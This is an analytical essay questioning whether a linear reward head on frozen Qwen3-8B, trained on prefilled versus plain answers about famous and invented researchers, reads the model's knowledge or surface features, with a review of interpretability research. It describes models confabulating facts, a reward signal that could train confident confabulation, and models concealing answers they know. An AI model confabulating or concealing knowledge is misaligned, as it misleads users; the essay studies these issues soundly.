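# Does a reward model that separates contrastive answers detect what the language model knows, or only surface features of the text?

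## What was measured, and why is its meaning in doubt?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on pairs of answers, one labeled "better" and the other "worse". They then use the score to rank what a language model writes, or to steer its further training. Most reward models are language models in which developers have replaced the small component that predicts the next word with one that outputs the score. The score therefore depends on what the language model has already computed about the text, so reward models can also be used to measure what information the language model contains. If a very small trained component can separate two sets of answers, the information that distinguishes them must already be present inside the language model.

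That inference is sound but limited, because two sets of answers rarely differ in only one way. An answer that admits ignorance about a person is often shorter than one that recounts the person's career. It also has a different tone, and in an experiment it may come from a different procedure. A component that separates the two sets perfectly may be using any or several of these differences, and its accuracy is the same in every case.

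The pseudonymous author kalomaze trained a small component on top of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, to score answers to questions about researchers, some famous and some nonexistent. *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, kalomaze's undated blog post that was online by August 2026, reports that the component scored the suitable answer above the unsuitable one in 100% of pairs for both groups. kalomaze takes this as a sign that the score tracks what the model knows, but the result could also have several other explanations.

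### A score from a hidden state

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Qwen3-8B, one of six dense models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), has 36 layers and, by the count in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), 8.2 billion parameters. Qwen's configuration file sets the length of each hidden state at 4,096 numbers. The model processes text from left to right, so each hidden state depends on its own token and everything before it. The hidden state at the end of an answer can carry information about the question, the answer and how the two fit together, as well as incidental information such as the answer's length.

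A reward head is the small trained function that turns a hidden state into a score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, a linear head that multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The score is $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the weights and $b$ is a constant. *CRISP* (2026) uses this head in its reward models, which are built on two smaller Qwen3 models, and trains the language model as well as the head.

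kalomaze froze the language model and trained the head alone. This suits the purpose, because nothing inside Qwen3-8B changes and the head can use only what the model already computes. Freezing also has a practical case behind it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers froze a network up to its last layer, retrained the head on a smaller dataset and got a more robust network. The same paper states the other side of the bargain: the head's weights depend entirely on the preference data. If the data contain a shortcut, nothing else in the training pushes against it.

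kalomaze's head takes in one token at one layer, and it has an unusual shape. A trained matrix $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers first turns the hidden state $x$ into another list of 4,096 numbers. The score is the sum of that list, times 0.01:

$$r = 0.01\sum_i (Wx)_i = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad \text{where } w_j = 0.01\sum_i W_{ij}.$$

The right-hand side shows that the 16.8 million trained numbers reduce to 4,096 effective weights, one for each number in the hidden state. The head is therefore equivalent to a standard linear head, as kalomaze also points out. kalomaze used the large matrix because it converged reliably, while a head with 4,096 directly trained weights did not. Step size may explain the difference. Every row of $W$ receives the same gradient, so all 4,096 rows move together. An optimiser such as Adam, which moves each number by a roughly fixed step, would then shift each effective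 weight about 41 times as far as it would shift a directly trained one. kalomaze does not name the optimiser, so this explanation is a guess.

Other researchers have given linear heads much more input. SWIFT, the reward function in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), takes the hidden states of all layers at every token and learns how much each token should count. It would need about 295,000 weights on a model with Qwen3-8B's dimensions. The kalomaze result is striking partly because it relies on much less input.

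### What the Bradley-Terry loss measures

The text that a language model writes in answer to a prompt is a completion. To train a head on pairs of completions, kalomaze used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that assigns every contestant $i$ a strength $p_i$ and puts the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If the strengths are exponentials of scores, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, the formula depends only on the gap between two scores:

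$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs. It is 0.69 when the head gives both completions the same score, and it falls towards zero as the gap widens in the right direction.

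kalomaze compares the method to the Elo ratings of chess, which turn wins and losses into a scale of playing strength. The comparison is fair as history, since the model did come from games between players. Its transfer to text is less well understood. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call it unclear why a formula from that setting should turn comparisons of answers into usable reward values, especially when each answer meets so few others. A chess player meets many opponents. A completion in a preference dataset may meet one.

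The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score therefore has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and converting it into a calibrated confidence requires a further step. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the loss identifies rewards only up to a baseline that depends on the prompt, as *A-IPO* (2025) describes. Training on pairs that share a prompt never compares an answer about a famous physicist with an answer about an invented one.

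kalomaze's preferred description of a Bradley-Terry reward model is that of a discriminator, a function that tells samples of one distribution from samples of another. The claim has a short derivation. Suppose that chosen completions to a prompt $x$ come from a distribution $p_c(y \mid x)$ and rejected ones from $p_r(y \mid x)$. Someone draws one completion from each and shuffles them into $y_1$ and $y_2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

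$$\frac{p_c(y_1 \mid x)\,p_r(y_2 \mid x)}{p_c(y_1 \mid x)\,p_r(y_2 \mid x) + p_c(y_2 \mid x)\,p_r(y_1 \mid x)},$$

and this equals the Bradley-Terry formula with the score

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

The ideal score is thus the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under the procedure that produced the chosen completions and its probability under the procedure that produced the rejected ones. A linear head can only approximate this score. kalomaze presents this interpretation as a strength, because it means reward models need not be the noisy copies of human taste they are reputed to be. But it also puts the score's meaning in doubt. The ratio reflects every difference between the two procedures, weighted by how well that difference distinguishes them, and the difference the designer had in mind gets no special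 weight.

### How kalomaze made the pairs

A contrastive dataset consists of pairs of completions to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, built to differ in a target property. For some years, researchers have made such pairs by instructing a model, without human judges. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) had a model answer once under a prompt that encouraged, say, harmlessness and once under a prompt that encouraged harm, then labelled each completion by its prompt. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built pairs of whole conversations. In the rejected conversation, a temporary instruction at each turn made the assistant's reply worse, and the stored conversation omitted that instruction.

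kalomaze followed the same idea with a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's own turn. Chat models receive a conversation as one long string, with markers that show whose turn it is. If a developer writes the first words after the marker for the model's turn, the model carries on as though those words were its own. *AuditBench* (2026) describes the effect as forcing the response to begin with the given text.

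The prompts are questions about two groups of researchers, one real and one invented. For the first group, kalomaze selected well-known researchers by filtering on daily Wikipedia page views, then generated synthetic questions about them with Wikipedia text in the context. For the second, kalomaze generated detailed questions about researchers who do not exist. It is unclear whether the Wikipedia text was in the context only when the questions were generated or also when Qwen3-8B answered them. If Qwen3-8B had the text while answering, its good answers about real people could be paraphrases of that text, with no recall involved.

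Qwen3-8B then produced 64 plain completions and 64 prefilled ones, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode off. (The plain ones also have a tiny prefill, because with thinking off, Qwen3's chat template puts an empty thinking block at the start of the model's turn, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) documents.) The prefill was a first-person note that begins "I'm not actually familiar with this name" and then plans the reply. The reply should deny awareness of the person, say that the model probably can't help with the question, and add that the person might not be real. It should also sound like a conversational commenter on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, be professional without being dry, and not ramble.

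So the note determines both what the completion claims and how it sounds. Yang and colleagues' second rule for writing a contrasting pair of prompts was to make the two as alike as possible, so that the outputs would not pick up unintended differences. They advised that this often deserves more effort than making the contrast strong. In their main example the prompts differ in a single word, "harmless" against "harmful", whereas kalomaze's two conditions differ by a whole paragraph of instructions, which one includes and the other omits.

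Before training, kalomaze removed the note from the data, so that the head would score only the text that came after it. The labels then depend on the group:

| Question about | Plain completion | Completion after the note |
|---|---|---|
| A real, well-known researcher | Substantive answer: chosen | False denial of knowledge: rejected |
| An invented researcher | Invented facts: rejected | Denial of knowledge: chosen |

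A hedge is a completion that says the model does not know the person, or that doubts the person exists. A confabulation is a completion that makes up facts about someone the model knows nothing about. For invented people, the two are easy to tell apart in principle because no facts exist; *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark with a task on nonexistent things, counts any information about them as hallucination. The labels swap between the two rows of the table. kalomaze introduced this label reversal because a head that always favoured hedges would train a model to deny things it knows, and the reversal does remove that shortcut, which is the simplest one.

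The labels in the bottom row follow the procedure, and nobody appears to have checked them against the content. kalomaze reports that the detailed questions about invented people lead to confabulation "a majority of the time", which leaves a minority of plain completions in which Qwen3-8B hedges without any note. That minority could be sizeable. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested a range of models with questions about more than 60,000 invented terms and entities, none of them people. On a subset of the invented entities, Qwen3-8B answered when it should have abstained in 4% of cases when asked whether the thing exists, and in 19% when asked where it took place. Questions that presume existence lead to more of these wrong answers, and kalomaze's detailed questions about a person's work presumably presume it more heavily than anything in that benchmark. Still, a model that abstains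 this readily will probably abstain on some of kalomaze's prompts too.

If such completions stayed in the data, the perfect accuracy is harder to explain by knowledge. For the same invented person, the head would have had to rank a hedge that followed the note higher than one that did not. Both completions deny knowing the person, so the head could distinguish them only by how they deny it. If kalomaze filtered such completions out, this difficulty disappears, but the post doesn't mention a filter.

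Hedges are also less clear-cut than the table suggests, because a "denial of knowledge" can include some confabulation. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions from several models by hand and found that 17% contained false or made-up information about related matters.

### The scores and their missing scale

Separation, the extent to which chosen completions score above rejected ones, has two usual measures. The margin is the mean difference in score, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs that the head ranks correctly. kalomaze reports both:

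| Question about | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | Margin | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real researchers | 2.08 | 0.36 | 1.73 | 100% |
| Invented researchers | 1.88 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 100% |

(The first margin is 1.73 and not 1.72 presumably because of rounding.)

These margins have no natural unit, so their size is hard to judge. The Bradley-Terry formula only lets us convert them into predicted preferences, and the average margins of 1.73 and 1.38 correspond to about 85% and 80%. These figures slightly overestimate the average prediction, because the sigmoid flattens out and pairs with wide margins raise the average margin more than the average prediction. The head was right every time, although its predictions implied that it would be wrong in at least 15% to 20% of cases, which shows that its scores are not calibrated probabilities.

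Doubling every weight in the head would double the margins, raise the predicted preferences to about 97% and 94%, and leave every ranking unchanged. Once a head ranks all its training pairs correctly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the size of the margin depends a good deal on the learning rate and on when training stopped. Longer training on the same data could have produced a margin of 5, for example. The margin also depends on kalomaze's factor of 0.01, whose stated purpose was only to keep the magnitudes of the loss manageable.

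Comparisons between the rows are also shaky. The margin is wider for real researchers, but perhaps only because a full answer about a famous scientist is easier to tell from a hedge than a confabulation is. The small gap between 0.36 and 0.50 does not show that the head learned to rank confabulations above false hedges, since training never compared the two. Both groups average near 2 for chosen answers and near 0.4 for rejected ones, which is mildly interesting because the loss does not require it. How interesting depends on how widely individual scores vary around those means. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a cautious approach to different training configurations, reporting reward differences separately for each one and using a shared reward model for comparisons across models.

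### The claim and the gaps in the evidence

kalomaze argues, more from the design than from the table, that removing the note and reversing the labels together "forces the learned projection to separate robustly known knowledge from the dubious kind" and keeps the head from relying on surface artefacts of the steering. In the closing remarks, kalomaze more cautiously recommends the approach for cases where the relevant information is "plausibly" already available to a linear function of the model's representations. kalomaze built the head to provide a reward for training Qwen3-8B to stop confabulating, and a reward can be useful for that without anyone knowing what it tracks. But the post doesn't give enough evidence for the stronger claim about knowledge.

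kalomaze doesn't say how many prompts there were, or whether the figure of 64 applies to each prompt or to the whole dataset. If each prompt has 64 completions of each kind, and every completion of one kind is paired with every completion of the other, a single prompt yields 4,096 pairs. If 64 is the total, each group may contain only a few dozen. A perfect result on 64 independent pairs is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 4.6%. Pairs that share a prompt aren't independent, so thousands of pairs from a handful of prompts would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

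It is also unclear whether the accuracy was measured on prompts that the head had not seen in training. kalomaze mentions held-out data, but in connection with the later reinforcement-learning run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a single pass over the data as the most common practice for training reward models, to avoid overfitting, and Li and colleagues stopped before completing two passes for the same reason. kalomaze does not report how many passes the head made. An accuracy of 100% on the training pairs would show that some set of weights separates those pairs, but not whether those weights would also separate answers about new people.

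The spread of the scores is missing too. If the margins for invented people followed a bell curve around 1.38, ranking 999 pairs in 1,000 correctly would take a standard deviation of about 0.45 or less. Perfect accuracy at this margin therefore means that either the scores cluster tightly or there were not many pairs, and the two means are not enough to tell which.

Length is the omission that bears most directly on the claim. kalomaze gives no word or token counts for any of the four groups of completions, although the note asks for brevity and the plain condition does not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a bias towards longer responses among the standard limitations of Bradley-Terry reward models and recommends explicitly removing the correlation between length and reward. kalomaze also gives no baseline to compare with the 100% accuracy, such as the accuracy of a rule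 that only counts words or of a head that only sees the question. If a word count and a guess about the type of question already reached 98%, that would leave very little for knowledge to explain.

kalomaze says that the head uses the hidden state of one token at one layer, but doesn't specify the token or the layer. The token's position matters because a hidden state at the end of a completion reflects the whole text, including its length and closing phrases, while one near the beginning reflects mostly the question and the opening words. The post also doesn't state explicitly that the question comes before the completion when the head scores it. It probably does, since that is standard practice and the label reversal would make little sense otherwise.

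Reward models have relied on surface features before. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post, split the hidden states of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters into separately interpretable features. One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know" and lowered the score. Removing that feature raised the score of one chosen completion from 4.79 to 6.02. A commenter then counted phrases in the human preference data behind the model. "I don't know" appeared only in the preferred answer in 165 cases and only in the other answer in 230, a fairly weak tilt. Several people in the discussion pointed out that the reward model was old and crude by current standards, but "I don't know" is the kind of phrase that a hedge contains.

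A more recent result comes closer to kalomaze's set-up. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also puts a linear head on frozen representations, in that case of images and text together. There the choice of training comparisons, along with the depth at which the head was attached, determined which signals the head extracted, and heads with similar benchmark scores turned out to have different specialisations. Applied to Qwen3-8B, this means that the 100% leaves at least six explanations standing, some of which could hold together:

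1. Knowledge awareness: Qwen3-8B has an internal signal of whether it can recall facts about the person, and the head scores a completion by whether its claim to know or not to know agrees with that signal.
2. Familiarity: the model registers that a name has come up often in its training text, which will usually be true of people with heavy Wikipedia traffic whether or not the model can recall the relevant facts.
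3. Question wording: the two groups of questions came from different recipes, so their phrasing and level of detail may reveal the group to a reader who recognises none of the names.
4. Length and style: the note asks for short, conversational replies, so the head may be sorting completions by how they are written.
5. Traces of the prefill: the completions continue a text that is no longer there, and their opening words or hidden states may still bear marks of it.
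6. Overfitting: 4,096 weights may have fitted accidents of a small set of prompts, in which case the accuracy would drop on new ones.

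## What would it mean for the model to represent that it knows something?

Knowledge awareness comes first on that list of explanations, and kalomaze's argument depends on it. But a claim that a score tracks "what the model knows" can refer to at least four different things in the hidden states, and a reward head could reach the same accuracy by reading any of them. Suppose someone asks a model where Marie Curie was born. The hidden states might carry:

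- The fact itself: information from which a trained reader of the hidden states could recover that the answer is Warsaw.
- Knowledge awareness: a signal of whether the model can recall facts about Curie. The signal doesn't contain the answer, much as people can be sure they know a song's title before it comes to mind.
- Familiarity: a signal that the name "Marie Curie" appeared often in the training text.
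- The truth of the completion: a signal of whether the answer that the model has just processed is correct.

A model can usually answer questions about a name that is familiar to it, but it may fail when the question is obscure. If someone asks who rented Curie her first room in Paris, the name is familiar and the model can recall plenty about her, but it probably has no record of the landlord. In that case, a confident answer would almost certainly be false. A name can also be familiar when the model has nothing to recall about the person, as with a photographer whose name appears under thousands of press pictures and nowhere else.

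| Question | Completion | Fact stored? | Can recall facts about the person? | Name familiar? | Completion true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie's birthplace | "Warsaw" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Curie's birthplace | "I don't know who that is" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Curie's first landlord in Paris | A made-up name | no | yes | yes | no |
| The photographer's birthplace | A made-up city | no | no | yes | no |
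| An invented physicist's birthplace | A made-up city | no | no | no | no |
| An invented physicist's birthplace | "I don't know who that is" | no | no | no | yes |

kalomaze's data consist of very famous researchers and nonexistent ones, so they contain cases like the top two rows and the bottom two. In those rows the columns for the fact, for recall and for familiarity always agree, and no accuracy figure on such data can show which of them the head uses. The column for truth matches kalomaze's labels on its own, since the true completions are the chosen ones. (The truth of a hedge is a fact about the model. "I don't know who that is" can be true of one model and false of another.) Some of the questions about real researchers may also have resembled the one about the landlord. If Qwen3-8B made up its answers to those, the procedure labelled confabulations as chosen.

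### Features that respond to known names

Much of the evidence for knowledge awareness comes from 2024. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether Google's Gemma 2 models could complete statements giving attributes, such as a film's director, for nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are rough, because a model can guess an attribute or fail on the few tested. But the labels measure what each model could recall, whereas kalomaze's filter on Wikipedia page views measures a researcher's fame.

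Ferrando and colleagues then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is zero on most tokens. For every feature they computed a separation score, the share of known entities on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones:

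$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}.$$

A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. For features that detect unknown entities, the subtraction is reversed. The score measures how often a feature is active, not how strongly, so it differs from the margin between reward scores. To avoid features that only work for, say, basketball, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded features that are active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features appeared in the middle layers.

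In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan". The features separate the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine" in the same way. Familiarity explains these examples at least as well as knowledge does, because someone who knows a lot about Michael Jordan would recognize his name despite the extra letter.

A more demanding check used 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, about which the models should be able to recall nothing:

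| Share of new songs on which the feature is active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| "Known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the "unknown" feature was inactive on nearly half of the songs in both Gemma models, and the "known" feature was active on more than a fifth in the larger one. Ferrando and colleagues note that some titles may overlap with the training data. A new song named after a common phrase would look familiar even if the model had learned no facts about it, so the errors may be another sign that the features partly track familiarity.

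They ruled out one crude version of that idea. Famous names are easier to predict token by token, so the features might only register how predictable a token is. But on general web text, the correlation between activation and predictability never exceeded 0.067. This test doesn't rule out the possibility that the features track how often the whole name has appeared.

The causal experiments make a stronger case. A researcher can "steer" a model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the hidden state while the model runs:

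$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d.$$

On 100 questions about unknown entities, Ferrando and colleagues raised the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B's chat version at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. The model then refused close to 100% of the questions for every type of entity. When they instead removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. They had found the features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to chat or to decline questions, so the refusal training seems to have used a signal that already existed.

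The model didn't know these entities, so refusing was the right response, and a general push towards refusal could also have produced the figure of nearly 100%. Better evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where raising the "unknown" feature also increased refusals about entities the model did know. However, the effects were weaker in that model and in Gemma 2 9B, and raising the "known" feature in Llama did not reduce refusals at all.

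The steering vector was also about twice as long as the hidden state, and its effects were uneven. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born in Berlin. At a strength of 400, it replied that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, still within the experiment's range, it described him as a professional soccer player.

How the signal acts is partly understood. Some attention heads (components that move information between tokens, unrelated to reward heads) copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model needs them. Raising the "unknown" feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, and raising the "known" feature increased it. This links the features to recall more directly than refusal rates do. Gemma 2 9B was again an exception. Its top "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than a random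 feature in only 1 of 10 comparisons, although the second-ranked feature did so in 9.

Even on the most favourable reading, these features describe the entity, not the question. A model reads left to right, so in "When was the player LeBron James born?" the activation at the end of the name cannot depend on the word "born". It would be the same if the question went on to ask for an obscure fact about him.

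Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal about the whole question at a token between the question and the answer in the chat version of Gemma 2B, a related model. They left out questions the model refused and searched for features that differed between correct answers and errors. The best feature would rank a random correct answer and a random error in the right order about 73% of the time, which is well above chance but far below kalomaze's 100%. The feature was also active on news text about a fire whose cause was still under investigation, so it may represent the general idea of something unknown.

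### Familiar names without facts

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar result using a different method and model, and it makes the weak point clearer. Researchers traced the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a circuit that is on by default and makes the model say it has too little information to answer. When a question concerns Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the circuit and the model answers. For "Michael Batkin", a name the model doesn't know, those features stay inactive and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model quite consistently asserted that he plays chess.

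The same suppression sometimes happens without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, as with the photographer in the table, the "known entity" features can still turn off the default refusal, and the model confabulates. Part of what looks like knowledge awareness in these models is therefore familiarity, and the difference affects what they write. It is harder to say how often this happens. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words.

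The distinction also matters for kalomaze's purpose. If the head reads something like these "known entity" features, it would rank every pair about a famous or an invented researcher correctly, but score a made-up biography of the photographer above an honest hedge. Training Qwen3-8B to raise this score could teach it to confabulate more confidently about people whose names it only partly recognises.

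### Whether hidden states register truth

The truth of a completion is a separate matter from recall, and researchers have looked for it separately. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, gave LLaMA-2 models the same question with a correct answer and with a false one. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question ($s_1$), at the end of the false answer ($s_2$) and at the end of the correct answer ($s_3$). Their "awareness score" is

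$$\cos(s_1, s_2) - \cos(s_1, s_3),$$

where the cosine is 1 for two states that point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge. A positive score means that the correct answer moved the state further than the false one did. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the average was positive for all three models tested.

This shows that the two kinds of answer affect the hidden state differently, but the answers also differ in wording. Duan and colleagues use the example of a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The correct answer is "Nothing happens" and the false one is "You grow watermelons in your stomach". The false answer is longer and repeats a word from the question, and these differences alone could keep the hidden state closer to where it started.

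The score can also change while the model's stored facts stay the same. Duan and colleagues put a sentence about the model's expertise before the question with the correct answer, and a sentence about its limited expertise before the question with the false answer. The score tended to rise, and it tended to fall when they swapped the two sentences. They take this as evidence that the score follows the model's confidence. Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage also raised the score. So if kalomaze's Wikipedia text was still in the context when the answers were scored, the head could have detected agreement with that text instead of Qwen3-8B's own knowledge.

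*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. If that is right, when a model assembles a false claim about a famous person from things it recalls, its internal states could look much like those for a true claim. A head that reads those states would then detect confabulations about invented people but miss the one about Curie's landlord.

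### When pair accuracy measures knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition of knowledge that looks made for kalomaze's result. They take a question $q$ and every pair made of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$. Given a function $S$ that scores answers, the model's knowledge is the share of those pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

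$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Knowledge is thus always relative to a scoring function. An external function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function ranks answers better than every external one.

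One of their example questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. The correct candidates are "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and the incorrect ones are "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives eight pairs. Ranking by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would write each answer gets 3 of the 8 right. Asking the model whether each answer is true and ranking by the probability of "True" gets 5. A linear classifier on the hidden states, which has the same form as a standard reward head, gets all 8.

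Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the linear classifier beat the external functions in all three models tested. The relative gap averaged 40%, and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also studies models that hallucinate answers they can decode.

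$K$ has the same formula as pair accuracy, but kalomaze's 100% does not by itself show perfect knowledge, because the formula would count any difference between two sets of text as "knowledge". $K$ is informative because of how the pairs are chosen. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question and name the same type of thing, such as two companies or two cities. Most candidates are also on-policy, meaning that the model itself produces them in that context, so nearly all the right and wrong answers come from the same procedure.

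Surface features help little in telling apart the answers in such pairs. Choosing the answer with more characters, for example, would get 4 of the 8 Volvo pairs right, the same as expected from guessing. But choosing answers that share a word with the question would get all 8, so a single question can still mislead. Gekhman and colleagues chose types of question whose answers are hard to guess, and the main evidence is the average over many questions.

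Their pairs are not perfectly matched either. In 64% of questions the model never produced the reference answer, so they added it by hand. They trained the classifier with the model's top answer as the correct example and a sampled error as the incorrect one, so it could have learned to favour whatever the model was most likely to write. That shortcut would have lowered its scores for correct answers that the model never wrote, which makes the 9% more convincing. They also kept the test facts out of the training data, so the classifier couldn't have learned those facts in training.

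kalomaze's pairs, which also differ in style and origin, are far from this standard. For invented researchers $K$ isn't even defined, because there is no correct answer to rank first. Ranking a hedge above a confabulation can show at most that the hidden states register doubt. Gekhman and colleagues make a related point about earlier studies that classified single statements as true or false: success there may come from a representation of uncertainty, and knowing that one answer is wrong doesn't guarantee knowing the right one.

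### Criteria for a genuine reading

If a head reads knowledge awareness, its score should vary with what the particular model can recall. If one model knows about a minor chemist and another doesn't, the same hedge in response to the same question about that chemist should score differently for each model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) runs a similar test on facts rather than hedges. It presents a question with candidate answers and reads from the model's internal states which one the model recognises as correct. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 on known items, where chance is 0.25. Recognition stayed high when a model concealed an answer it knew. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, recognition fell to the same level as for questions whose answers the model had never known.

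That level was 0.28 to 0.40, slightly above chance, so the method may also pick up partial knowledge or a clue in the candidates. kalomaze's experiment has no comparable change in knowledge. The researchers are famous enough that almost any model would know them. Finding out how much a reader could tell from the question alone would require a separate measurement.

The score should also change little when the wording changes. Gekhman and colleagues' full definition averages over every paraphrase of a question, although they tested only one wording of each because of cost. For a reward head, the same must apply to completions. "I'm not familiar with her work" and "That name means nothing to me" make nearly the same claim, so they should get similar scores, whether the tone is chatty or formal. A sentence of encouragement before the question shouldn't change the score much either, since it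 adds no facts.

Whether the model must also use the signal is more debatable. A linear head can find information that has no effect on what the model writes, and the answers that never appeared in 1,000 attempts might be an example. Requiring use would exclude much of what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge. This requirement is too strict for the modest claim that the information is present and that a reward could use it.

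But the claim that a model represents *that it knows* something is about how the model works, so it matters whether the model uses the signal. The steering experiments count as evidence because changing the signal changed whether the model answered. The same experiment could be run with kalomaze's head, whose 4,096 effective weights also define a direction. The head's 100% accuracy doesn't show whether moving Qwen3-8B's hidden states along that direction would make the model more or less willing to answer.

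## How easily can a linear head separate two sets of text?

Perfect accuracy on kalomaze's task means little if the task was easy. Kalomaze's large matrix has no more capacity than a head of 4,096 directly trained weights, and it changes only how training proceeds.

That route should be easy in principle. The score is linear in the trained parameters and the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum with either head. The relevant count for overfitting is the 4,096 weights, which is still a lot.

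### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Let $\Delta = h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$ be the difference between the two hidden states in a pair. A linear head with direction $w$ ranks the pair correctly when $w \cdot \Delta > 0$. To rank $m$ pairs correctly, the head needs a single $w$ that has a positive dot product with all $m$ difference vectors.

Now suppose that the labels are worthless, and a coin toss decides which completion in each pair counts as chosen. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of $\Delta$. How often would a perfect $w$ still exist? Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, give the answer, which they credit to Ludwig Schläfli and J. G. Wendel. The vectors have to be in general position, which means that any $d$ of them are linearly independent, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Then the number of sign assignments,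 out of $2^m$, that allow a perfect $w$ is

$$C(m,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{m-1}{k},$$

and the probability of a perfect fit is $C(m,d)/2^m$.

The proof adds one vector at a time. In the version by Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, every solvable assignment for the old vectors extends to at least one assignment for the enlarged set. It extends to two if some perfect $w$ is exactly perpendicular to the new vector, because a slight tilt of $w$ then puts the new vector on either side. Making $w$ perpendicular to a given vector uses up one dimension, so there are $C(m,d-1)$ such cases, and

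$$C(m+1,d) = C(m,d) + C(m,d-1).$$

*Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (2008) gives a simpler way to read the result. The probability of a perfect fit equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $m-1$ tosses of a fair coin. If $m$ is no larger than $d$, there are at most $d-1$ tosses, so a perfect fit is certain. If $m = 2d$, there are $2d-1$ tosses, and the chance is exactly one half because heads and tails are equally likely to be in the minority. For example, four random arrows in two dimensions all fall within some half-circle half of the time.

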